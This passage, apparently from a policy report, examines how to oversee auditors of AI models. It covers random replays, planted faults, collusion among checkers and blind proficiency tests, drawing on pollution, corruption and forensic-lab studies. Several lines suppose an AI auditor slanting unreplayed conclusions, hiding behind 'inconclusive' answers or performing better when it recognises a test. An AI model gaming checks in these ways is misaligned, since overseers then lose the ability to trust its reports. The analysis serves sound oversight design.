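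The calculation assumes that the overseer knows what the auditor gains by cheating. An overseer who counts only saved labour may put s at $5,000. But if an honest bad score would cost the auditor a $1 million contract, a $100,000 penalty can't deter cheating at any replay rate, because the auditor would be $900,000 better off even if every audit were replayed. Replays can deter an auditor from slanting results to please a client only if the auditor has more to lose than the client's business is worth.

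### How many evaluations to replay, and which ones

The inspection game treats each evaluation separately, but a developer or regulator will usually want to know how likely a sample is to expose a bad audit. Suppose ten of the 200 evaluations are false and the overseer replays 20 at random. The sample misses all ten only if they all fall among the 180 that nobody replays. The chance of this is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) = 0.34

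so the overseer has a 66% chance of catching at least one. For a 95% chance of a catch, the overseer would have to replay 51 evaluations when ten are false, and 190 when one is.

To deter the auditor, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the auditor's total saving from skipping evaluations. The table shows the smallest single penalty that would deter an auditor who saves $5,000 per skipped evaluation and faces 20 random replays.

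| False evaluations out of 200 | Chance of catching at least one | Auditor's saving | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 41% | $25,000 | $61,000 |
| 10 | 66% | $50,000 | $76,000 |
| 20 | 89% | $100,000 | $112,000 |
| 200 | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |

Deterring a single false evaluation requires a penalty of ten times what the auditor saves, while deterring ten requires only about one and a half times the total saving, though the penalty in dollars is still larger. A flat fine of $100,000 would deter an auditor from skipping one evaluation or ten, but an auditor who skipped 17 or more would come out ahead on average. The overseer can instead charge the fine for each false evaluation that a replay exposes. Each false evaluation then has a 10% chance of incurring a $100,000 fine, for an expected fine of $10,000, twice what the auditor saves by skipping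 it.

These figures hold only if a replay always exposes a false score. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of ten false scores falls from 66% to about 40%. Replays can also raise false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) adds this possibility to the inspection game.

An overseer doesn't have to choose evaluations purely at random, and the PCAOB usually doesn't. Suppose 50 of the 200 evaluations concern weapons and cyberattacks, and the overseer suspects that most of the false scores are among them. If eight of the ten false scores are there, it makes sense to take all 20 replays from that group. But an auditor who discovers this rule can put all ten false scores among the other 150 evaluations.

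| How the overseer chooses 20 evaluations | Chance of a catch if 8 of the 10 false scores are in the suspect group | Chance if the auditor hides all 10 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 66% | 66% |
| All from the 50 suspect evaluations | 99% | 0% |
| Ten at random from each group | 88% | 51% |

Pure random selection gives the same protection wherever the auditor hides false scores. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how much of the auditor's work is bad, which a sample of suspicious cases cannot. Risk-based selection finds more false scores if the overseer has guessed correctly where they are and the auditor hasn't learned the selection rule. Both methods become useless if the list of chosen evaluations leaks to the auditor, as the KPMG case showed.

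The inspection game suggests a compromise in which the replay rate for each evaluation is just above s/F. Evaluations that are more tempting to slant need a higher rate, but none should have a rate of zero. Suppose a false score is worth $30,000 to the auditor in the weapons and cyber group and $5,000 elsewhere, and being caught costs $100,000. The overseer should then replay more than 30% of the 50 sensitive evaluations and more than 5% of the others. That takes 16 replays in the sensitive group and 8 in the rest, 24 in total. Using the sensitive group's rate for every evaluation would take 61. The overseer can publish the rates, since knowing them doesn't help the auditor as long as the selection of individual evaluations stays secret.

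### Planting faults

An overseer can also use planted-fault tests. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed making the auditor's pay depend on them.

An earlier draft of *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, pays Bob to count the till each night and tell her if any money is missing. A bonus for reporting a shortage, or for reporting none, would encourage Bob to give that answer every night without counting, and with a fixed wage he could also skip the count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn him his wage.

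The payments for an AI auditor follow from the same reasoning. Suppose an evaluation costs the auditor $5,000 and the overseer plants a fault in 5% of cases. The overseer pays $5,263 for a correct report of no fault and $100,000 for a correct report of a fault. An auditor who does no work and always gives the same report, whether "fault" or "no fault", earns $5,000 on average. An auditor who does the work earns $10,000 on average, or $5,000 after costs. All three strategies are equally profitable, so raising both payments slightly makes honest work the most profitable.

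Planted faults are common outside economics. Rahman gives the example of US airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on its X-ray operators' screens. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which hires people online for small tasks, mixes images of known quality into those tasks.

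The reward for finding a planted fault must be larger when such faults are rarer. If the overseer plants a fault in only 1% of cases, the reward rises to $500,000, although the auditor's average pay stays the same. Real overseers can't make unlimited payments, and Rahman acknowledges that a cap on payments limits what the scheme can achieve.

Collusion is a more serious problem. In Rahman's main example, a worker called Friday sometimes follows secret instructions to slack off, and a monitor called Robinson has to notice. If Friday tells Robinson about the instructions, Robinson can collect his pay without looking. Rahman found a version of the contract that discourages Friday from revealing the instructions for nothing, but no version that stops Robinson from buying the information. Adding a second worker makes a collusion-resistant contract possible. For an AI audit, this means the developer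 should not know where the faults are. This is hard to arrange because the overseer needs the developer's help to put an altered model in front of the auditor.

The bare contract would also penalise an auditor for finding a real fault that nobody had planted. On a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage if he reports a shortage, even if a thief has taken money from the till. This does no harm in Rahman's model, where properly paid workers follow their instructions and no other faults arise, but AI models have plenty of faults that nobody planted. An overseer would have to check unexpected reports and pay for the correct ones, which brings back some of the work of replaying evaluations.

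### Who checks the overseer?

All these schemes need an overseer who replays the right number of evaluations, keeps the sample secret and pays the promised rewards. That person may also need checking, and if every checker needs another checker, enforcement requires an infinite number of them. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces this worry to the Roman poet Juvenal.

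Hurwicz thought the chain could end in several ways. One is with people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power to restrain others. He called them intervenors and thought that well-functioning societies try to appoint them as judges and rulers. Voters can also act as the top level, by removing officials who tolerate corruption below them. Even selfish people may stop corruption. In Hurwicz's example, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that also helped their own careers. His last suggestion is a circle in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

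Strulovici (2021) was less optimistic in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, which assumes that nobody has scruples and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal. To stop an overseer from taking a bribe to stay silent, the reward for exposing a culprit must be at least as large as the fine the culprit would otherwise avoid. But a large reward tempts the overseer to invent accusations. Because the next overseer will not always catch a false accusation, the fine for making one must be larger than the reward.

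Rewards and fines must therefore grow at every level. Suppose each overseer investigates honestly and detects an invented accusation 80% of the time. If the fine at the bottom is $100,000, the next overseer must be offered a reward of $100,000 and face a fine of at least $125,000 for lying. Ten levels up, the fine exceeds $900,000. If payments have any limit, honest checking must fail at some level, and the overseers below it then lose their own reason to be honest. Strulovici concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians when payments are limited and neighbours are corruptible.

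That result depends heavily on the assumption that every guardian can be bribed. One honest overseer would end the chain, and Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. But preventing bribery still costs money when nobody can tell who is honest, because the owner in Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) has to pay honest auditors the same reward for refusing a bribe as dishonest ones. If nine auditors in ten are honest and the reward is $100,000, she pays $1 million in rewards for each dishonest auditor she deters. She may prefer to tolerate some corruption, although this weakens the check on everyone else.

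Hurwicz's circle resembles peer cross-audit. Strulovici points out that guards in a circle have indirect power over their own guards, which makes collusion easier. The simplest case is two firms that review each other every year. Suppose that firm A finds a serious fault in firm B's work and would gain $100,000 by reporting it. If it does, firm B will look harder for faults in A's work from the next year on, which will cost A $50,000 a year. If A values each year's losses at 80% of the previous year's, the retaliation would cost it the equivalent of $200,000 today, which is more than it would gain by reporting, so it keeps quiet. The firms can collude in this way without paying each other or discussing it, as long as each understands that the other will keep quiet in return.

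A reviewer can also be lenient by not looking very hard. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying a supervisor to misreport a finding from paying the supervisor to stop looking. The overseer of a peer review would find it harder to prove that a reviewer had stopped looking than that the reviewer had misreported a finding, because a reviewer who stops looking has no finding to hide. A planted fault could expose both kinds of leniency.

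Leniency is more likely when the same firms expect to deal with each other again. Kofman and Lawarrée note that their scheme for setting two auditors against each other works less well if the auditors can communicate or interact repeatedly. Tirole makes a similar point about long relationships within organisations, and suggests that the problem may explain why some organisations use outside consultants or move civil servants between posts.

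Drawing reviewers at random makes retaliation less likely. If there are six firms and an outsider randomly picks each firm's reviewer every year, firm B has a one-in-five chance of reviewing A in any year. The expected cost of retaliation falls from $200,000 to $40,000, and A should now report the fault. With three firms, the expected cost is $100,000, which exactly cancels the gain from reporting. Random assignment also fails if firms punish a harsh reviewer together, and a handful of firms whose staff all know each other could easily do so.

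## Field experiments on audit reform

Auditors have less reason to please a client that did not choose them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) tested this idea on working auditors in Gujarat, India. With the state's pollution regulator, they changed how half of the industrial plants in two regions got their auditors, then checked how truthfully those auditors reported.

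### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 a court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

Gujarat already had accreditation and firm rotation. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, would have cost about $800. So many auditors were probably not taking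 all the readings they reported.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat $900 from a central pool, so the fee didn't depend on the client or the result. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, for the same pollutants at the same spots. The auditors knew that 20% would be checked, but the colleges came unannounced. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700, which kept the average at $900.

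The re-measurement resembles a blind replay in which outsiders set the sampling rate. Duflo and colleagues also consider it a good substitute for the planted faults that Rahman proposed. Pollution already varies unpredictably, so an auditor who has not measured it cannot know what the college's re-measurement will find.

### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. Those auditors' conduct is clearest in the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and put 73% in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

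Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in the range where the auditors' readings bunched, and 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The bunching could have been innocent if plants cleaned up just enough to pass, because cleaning up costs money, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings would have bunched in the same range.

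The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect polluters had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. But an auditor who skipped the measurement and wrote down a number just under the limit would make a very clean plant look dirtier. Such a number is a safe choice because it passes without looking too good.

An overseer could look for the same pattern in AI audits, for example by checking if scores for hacking skill cluster just below the level at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. This takes little work because it doesn't require replays, but it does require many audits against the same threshold. There may again be an innocent explanation, since a developer might really have stopped improving a model just short of the threshold. Replays could then show whether the scores were real.

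The new rules made a large difference:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

False passes fell by about 80%, though the auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the results to account for the missing audits, the estimated fall in false passes shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

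Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors don't explain the result. Checking the firms' qualifications could not have predicted this difference, because their honesty depended on who had hired them and who might check their work.

### What the plants did

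About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because those plants had long records of violations.

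The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up the most and many of them were still over the limit. These plants acted because honest audits exposed them to a greater risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

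Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. They also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator. According to the project's grant report on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### Which change did the work?

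The trial can't fully show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some re-measurement.

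The higher fee is the easiest part of the reform to rule out as a sufficient cause. It raised auditors' pay by about $420 per audit on average, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have had to spend about $520 more per audit to do the work properly.

The accuracy pay began a year after the other three changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution than the others from the start, so the other changes had some effect without the accuracy pay. Their reported pollution then drifted down during the first year. When the accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old rules, where it stayed roughly flat. The plants under the new rules were probably getting cleaner over this period, so the jump is hard to explain unless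 the auditors had become more truthful.

But the bonus may not explain all of the improvement. To show auditors how it worked, the researchers first scored the auditors' readings from the year before. Seeing that score may have mattered as much as the $350 difference between the top and bottom pay rates to an auditor who had doubted that anyone would use the re-measurements. The mix of audit firms also changed between the two years. The evidence for accuracy pay is therefore weaker than the evidence for the package, which rests on random assignment of the plants.

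Re-measurement alone may also have improved reporting. After the colleges began visiting plants still audited under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at those plants, apparently because they realised that someone might now check there too.

### What became of the reform

In 2012 Gujarat's regulator accepted the advice to assign auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee, and it cited the trial in its revised scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. Both organisations have a stake in the trial, since 3ie helped to fund it and the four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network. Adopting the rule also doesn't show that audits across the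 state became more honest. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken if the people doing the re-measuring began to collude with the auditors.

### Raising the audit rate

The Gujarat trial used a single sampling rate, so it can't show whether 10% would have worked as well as 20%. Experiments in Indonesia and Brazil varied the rate. The people audited were local officials rather than auditors, but an auditor facing a replay is in much the same position as an official facing an audit.

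Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with government money. Normally, the government's audit agency had about a 4% chance of auditing a village. Before construction began, Olken arranged for a random group of villages to hear that the agency would certainly audit them and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

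To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, and Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost in construction, so his team first measured the normal loss by building four short roads where they knew nothing was stolen. Missing spending was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Most of Olken's other estimates of this reduction are also between eight and nine percentage points, although one is about five.

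A lot of money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because punishment was far less likely than the audit itself. The auditors found some problem in 90% of the villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger, which could not prove theft. In villages whose head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, missing spending fell to about 6%. Officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors did not examine. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. An AI auditor that knows an overseer will replay only its numerical scores could similarly slant its written conclusions.

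Olken also tested anonymous comment forms for villagers to report problems. Missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points where schools handed out the forms, though the estimate is imprecise, and did not fall where neighbourhood heads did. Comments on the forms from the heads were also more favourable, which suggests that the heads had given them to supporters of the project.

Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft. Olken tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so he could not tell how well a rate in between would work, but he suspected that 25% or 50% might bring most of the benefit for much less money.

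Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested a rate in that range in Brazil. They worked with the federal audit agency, which told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of being audited from about 5% to 25%, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The result fits Olken's guess, but the two studies measured corruption too differently to show how corruption changes with the audit rate.

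The same increase had no detectable effect on local health services, even though patients complained of absent doctors and clinics that were closed during opening hours. Litschig and Zamboni suggest that this is because violations in health services are harder to prove than those in purchasing and carry lighter penalties. Purchasing leaves a paper trail, and breaking the rules can lead to fines or prison. When a patient says that a clinic was closed, the staff can deny it, the auditor can't tell who is right, and the worst penalty is losing a job.

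Brazil's regular audits, for which the agency draws municipalities in a public lottery, show how audits change expectations. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Both groups had faced the same chance of selection, so the comparison tests the effect of having been through an audit, not of a higher audit rate. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and an earlier audit made legal action 20% more likely.

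Mayors did not know how many lotteries the government would hold, so Avis and colleagues think they judged the risk of an audit from experience. They also learned from audits elsewhere, since corruption in towns with local media fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring town that was audited. An overseer of AI auditors could therefore deter more bad work by publicising each replay and any penalty that followed, as long as it kept its future samples secret.

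### From chimney readings to AI risk

A chimney's soot has a true level that a second person can measure, but a single mismatch in Gujarat proved little, because the college usually took its reading days after the auditor and emissions could have changed in between. Many readings together showed that the auditors were misreporting, because honest errors would have gone in both directions and theirs mostly made the plants look cleaner. Scores from AI evaluations can be checked in the same way. If an auditor's scores for dangerous skills are lower than the replayed scores in 35 out of 40 evaluations, chance is a poor explanation, even if no single gap is large.

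An overseer has no measurement against which to check a judgement that a model's catastrophic risk is low. It could pay auditors for agreeing with a second auditor, but this would reward them for guessing the other's opinion. Auditors can also dispute a charge of poor judgement, as staff at a Brazilian clinic could, so more frequent checks may do little to deter bad judgements.

Random assignment and central payment don't have this problem, because they remove a reason to please the client even when the audit's conclusion can't be tested. For judgements about AI risk, they are the most useful part of the Gujarat package, but they will be harder to arrange. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and each audit took about three days on site. An AI audit can take months, and few organisations can do one. If three firms are qualified and one of them sells consulting to the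 developer, only two can be included in the draw. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and AI auditors would probably need them too.

The law also required the plants in Gujarat to be audited, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. A developer that has only made a voluntary promise could refuse a strict auditor, or accept one and ignore the findings. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants that every auditor had to measure, whereas AI auditors negotiate the scope with the developer. Whoever assigns the auditors would therefore also need to set a minimum list of tests.

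## Blind tests of forensic, drug and chemical laboratories

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could only compare their chimney readings with the auditors', because nobody knew the true amount of soot. Laboratories can be checked more strictly through proficiency testing. Somebody prepares a sample with known contents, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol, and sees whether the laboratory gets the right answer. Every accredited forensic laboratory has to take part.

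In an open test, the laboratory knows that the sample is a test but not what is in it. In a blind test, the sample looks like ordinary casework. In a double-blind test, the people who deliver the sample also don't know that it is a test, so they can't give it away. Anti-doping authorities use the terms differently. They call a test blind if the laboratory knows that it is being tested but not what the sample contains, and double-blind if the laboratory doesn't know that it is being tested.

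### Laboratories do better when they know it is a test

Laboratories can take more care with open test samples than with routine ones. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they analyse a routine sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories that stop all other work and recalibrate their instruments before a test.

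In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent blood from the same batches to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as test samples and disguised as ordinary patient samples. A result was unacceptable if it missed the target by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. The laboratories returned unacceptable results for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

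In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the disguised samples. Seven passed the open test but scored below the 80% pass mark on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences were too small to matter to patients, but two of the seven laboratories made errors serious enough to call for an investigation, and neither had shown any sign of trouble in the open test.

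In a 1977 national study, crime laboratories showed the same pattern, with more false positives and false negatives on disguised samples than on open ones, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). An open test of an AI auditor would therefore probably exaggerate even its skill at finding faults, because it would measure the auditor's best effort.

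### When the second examiner knows the first answer

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, which searched a database of more than 47 million people for similar prints. An FBI examiner named Green concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. John Massey, a retired examiner working under contract, and Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, already knew Green's conclusion when they checked the match, and both agreed with it.

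In April the Spanish police told the FBI that the print was not Mayfield's. The FBI laboratory stood by its identification, and agents arrested Mayfield in May. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew the match.

Seven fingerprint experts whom the FBI asked what had gone wrong said that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. The Inspector General found too little evidence to agree. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes, and colleagues said he was not easily swayed. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two had biased him, but he had only reviewed their results and was not the formal verifier. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed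 expert from outside the FBI, had also matched the print to Mayfield.

Moses's mistake is weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because he knew the FBI's conclusion even though he was independent of the FBI. He said that when he had counted eight matching details, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A second AI auditor with no ties to the first could be influenced in the same way if it had seen the first one's scores.

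The two men's prints were also unusually similar. Of the 15 matching details Green charted, ten corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, so an examiner who knew nothing of Green's conclusion might have made the same mistake. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, and none was among the seven details Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's prints. He had apparently read them into the blurred crime-scene print after seeing them in Mayfield's. The FBI now makes examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints.

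In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) tested how far outside information can sway fingerprint experts. Five experts had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had judged a definite match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague then presented the pair as the prints that the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone. Only one expert still called them a match. Three said they definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

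The experiment tested only five experts, and the hint was about as strong as possible. No expert judged their old prints again without a hint, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Dror and Charlton added this comparison in a 2006 follow-up, in which six experts each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They changed four of 24 decisions when given a hint, such as that the suspect had confessed, and two of 24 without one. Ordinary hints may therefore have a much smaller effect than the first experiment suggests, but these numbers are too small to measure it.

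Knowing the first answer may also discourage disagreement. Wieners had led his unit since 2001, and by the time of the Mayfield investigation he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Hundl and colleagues report that in Houston, a second firearms examiner who could not see the first one's notes reached a different conclusion in eight of 40 cases. The comparison is loose, because the Houston cases involved firearms rather than fingerprints and the examiners resolved all eight differences by discussion. FBI examiners may have resolved some of their own differences without telling Wieners.

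The FBI has since introduced blind verification, the laboratory equivalent of blind replay, in which a second examiner repeats a real case without knowing the first conclusion. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) explains that the laboratory uses it mainly when a conclusion rests on a single print. Staff tried to create decoy prints to mix in with the real ones, but found this too time-consuming. Instead, they send matches, exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification, so the second examiner cannot infer the first answer from the request. A supervisor picks the second examiner from another team and provides unmarked photographs. Examiners said they couldn't guess the first examiner's conclusion.

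This is an easy way to address a problem from the theory of collusion, where an overseer who replays only favourable results reveals that any result chosen for replay was favourable. The overseer of an AI audit could likewise include some unfavourable results in every batch of replays. Some evidence suggests that independent repetition catches errors. The Inspector General reports that in an FBI study of examiners' accuracy, comparing the answers of different examiners who had judged the same prints exposed every false match and most of the false exclusions.

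### Houston's disguised cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, has mixed fake cases into its real ones since September 2015. It publicly announced that analysts in three of its disciplines no longer knew whether they were doing casework or taking a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

A separate quality team prepares the cases. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a certified alcohol content, removes the supplier's label and packs the tubes in the kit that the police use. It adds an invented name and driving licence number, an address from an online map and a case number from the police system. Several officers let the team submit requests in their names, and the team warns them each time so that they don't reveal the test if an analyst calls. The police also supply drugs and guns that they were about to destroy. For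 fingerprint cases, staff volunteers have their prints in the local database under false names.

The target in 2018 was 5% of each section's casework, which came to 30 drug cases, 14 toxicology cases and one firearms case a month. By the end of that year the team had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had completed 901. Forty of these were blind verifications, in which the examiners knew they were taking part. They identified 51 of the other 861 (about 6%) as tests.

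Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the team began writing with their non-dominant hands. Somebody had left fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would hold one. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Analysts win a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and pay $1 for wrongly flagging a real case. This helps the team disguise the tests better, but it also encourages analysts to keep looking for them.

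Hundl and colleagues, who work at or with the centre, report that all 901 results were satisfactory, but the tests exposed two lapses in procedure. An analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and two people overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. In another case, an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right and the expected answer was wrong, because the quality team had contaminated the sample when making it.

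A perfect record is stronger evidence of accuracy when it covers more cases. In toxicology, analysts completed 381 blind test cases and recognized 13 as tests. A section that got 1% of its cases wrong would have only about a 2% chance of completing the other 368 without an error. But the audio and video section had completed just four cases, and a section that got half its cases wrong would have about a 6% chance of getting all four right.

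The definition of a satisfactory result also matters. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, followed the firearms tests until June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns, and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they often reached no conclusion:

| True answer | Comparisons | Examiners said "inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 119 (31%) |
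| Different guns | 143 | 106 (74%) |

The centre counts these inconclusive answers as satisfactory, because professional standards allow them and the team had deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that mark bullets poorly. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have had a perfect record too. An AI auditor could likewise avoid being marked wrong by reporting that the evidence was insufficient. Anyone who tests auditors should therefore decide beforehand which cases a competent auditor should be able to settle.

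### Quotas set from outside

Houston chose its 5% and can lower it whenever money is short. Federal agencies that test their own staff for drugs must follow guidelines from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which require them to add blind samples equal to at least 3% of the specimens they collect, up to 400 a year. The cap is sensible because the chance of detecting errors depends mainly on the number of blind samples. If one laboratory received all 400 and got 1% of specimens wrong, the chance of at least one error among the blind samples would be about 98%.

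Large transport employers used to have a similar duty, with a quota of 1% and a cap of 50 blind specimens a quarter for each laboratory. The Department of Transportation (2017) abolished it from 1 January 2018. This saved employers the cost of buying and submitting the specimens, and the laboratories still had to pass HHS inspections and quarterly proficiency tests. But the proficiency tests are open, and the blood-lead study suggests that open tests can miss a good deal.

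Transport workers can also ask for a test of a second portion of their specimen if the first tests positive or they seem to have tampered with it. Department of Transportation rules require a different certified laboratory to do this second test. It can catch false positives but not false negatives, because a worker who has passed has no reason to ask for it. Someone other than the worker must be able to order a second test to catch false negatives, and the same applies to false passes in AI audits. Requiring two laboratories can also hold up testing altogether. The department has approved saliva tests, but when it later revised its rules, no laboratory was certified to analyse them.

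The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, divides the sample between them. It adds control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, and does not tell the laboratories which is which. Each batch therefore combines a blind replay with a planted-fault test. The laboratories know the batch contains controls, so the organisation only has to make the controls look like the real sample, without inventing a cover story.

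The World Anti-Doping Agency sends disguised samples to the laboratories it accredits, but a corrupt laboratory can pass such tests. Richard McLaren's 2016 investigation for the agency found that when Moscow's laboratory detected a banned drug, it told the Russian sports ministry, and it reported the sample as clean if the ministry decided to protect the athlete. The ministry would have no reason to protect the source of a disguised test sample, so the laboratory could report that sample correctly and still cover up for athletes the ministry protected. Similarly, a fake client would not reveal that an AI auditor goes easy on its largest real client, so the test would have to arrive as part of the real client's work.

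### Which parts of an AI audit could be blinded

Houston's programme works because the samples are cheap, can plausibly pass as real casework and have a true answer that everyone accepts. Blood tubes were its largest supply cost, at about $29,000 in 2018, though Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. It also depends on the police, who are the laboratory's customers and want accurate results, whereas a developer paying for its own audit may not want them.

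These conditions are harder to meet in American DNA laboratories. Congress raised the idea of blind tests for them in 1994, and *The feasibility of external blind DNA proficiency testing* (2003) describes the national study that followed. The projected cost of testing about 150 laboratories once a year ranged from $220,000 to $1.5 million. The study's advisers also worried about police officers deceiving laboratories and about fictional people entering the national DNA database. They recommended putting off blind tests. They thought re-analysing the evidence from randomly chosen closed cases would be simpler and provide almost the same information.

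The table applies the three conditions to AI auditing. The ratings are judgements.

| Part of the audit | Cheap sample? | Plausible disguise? | Agreed true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring transcripts | Yes | Yes, among hundreds of real ones | Usually, if the task has a clear goal |
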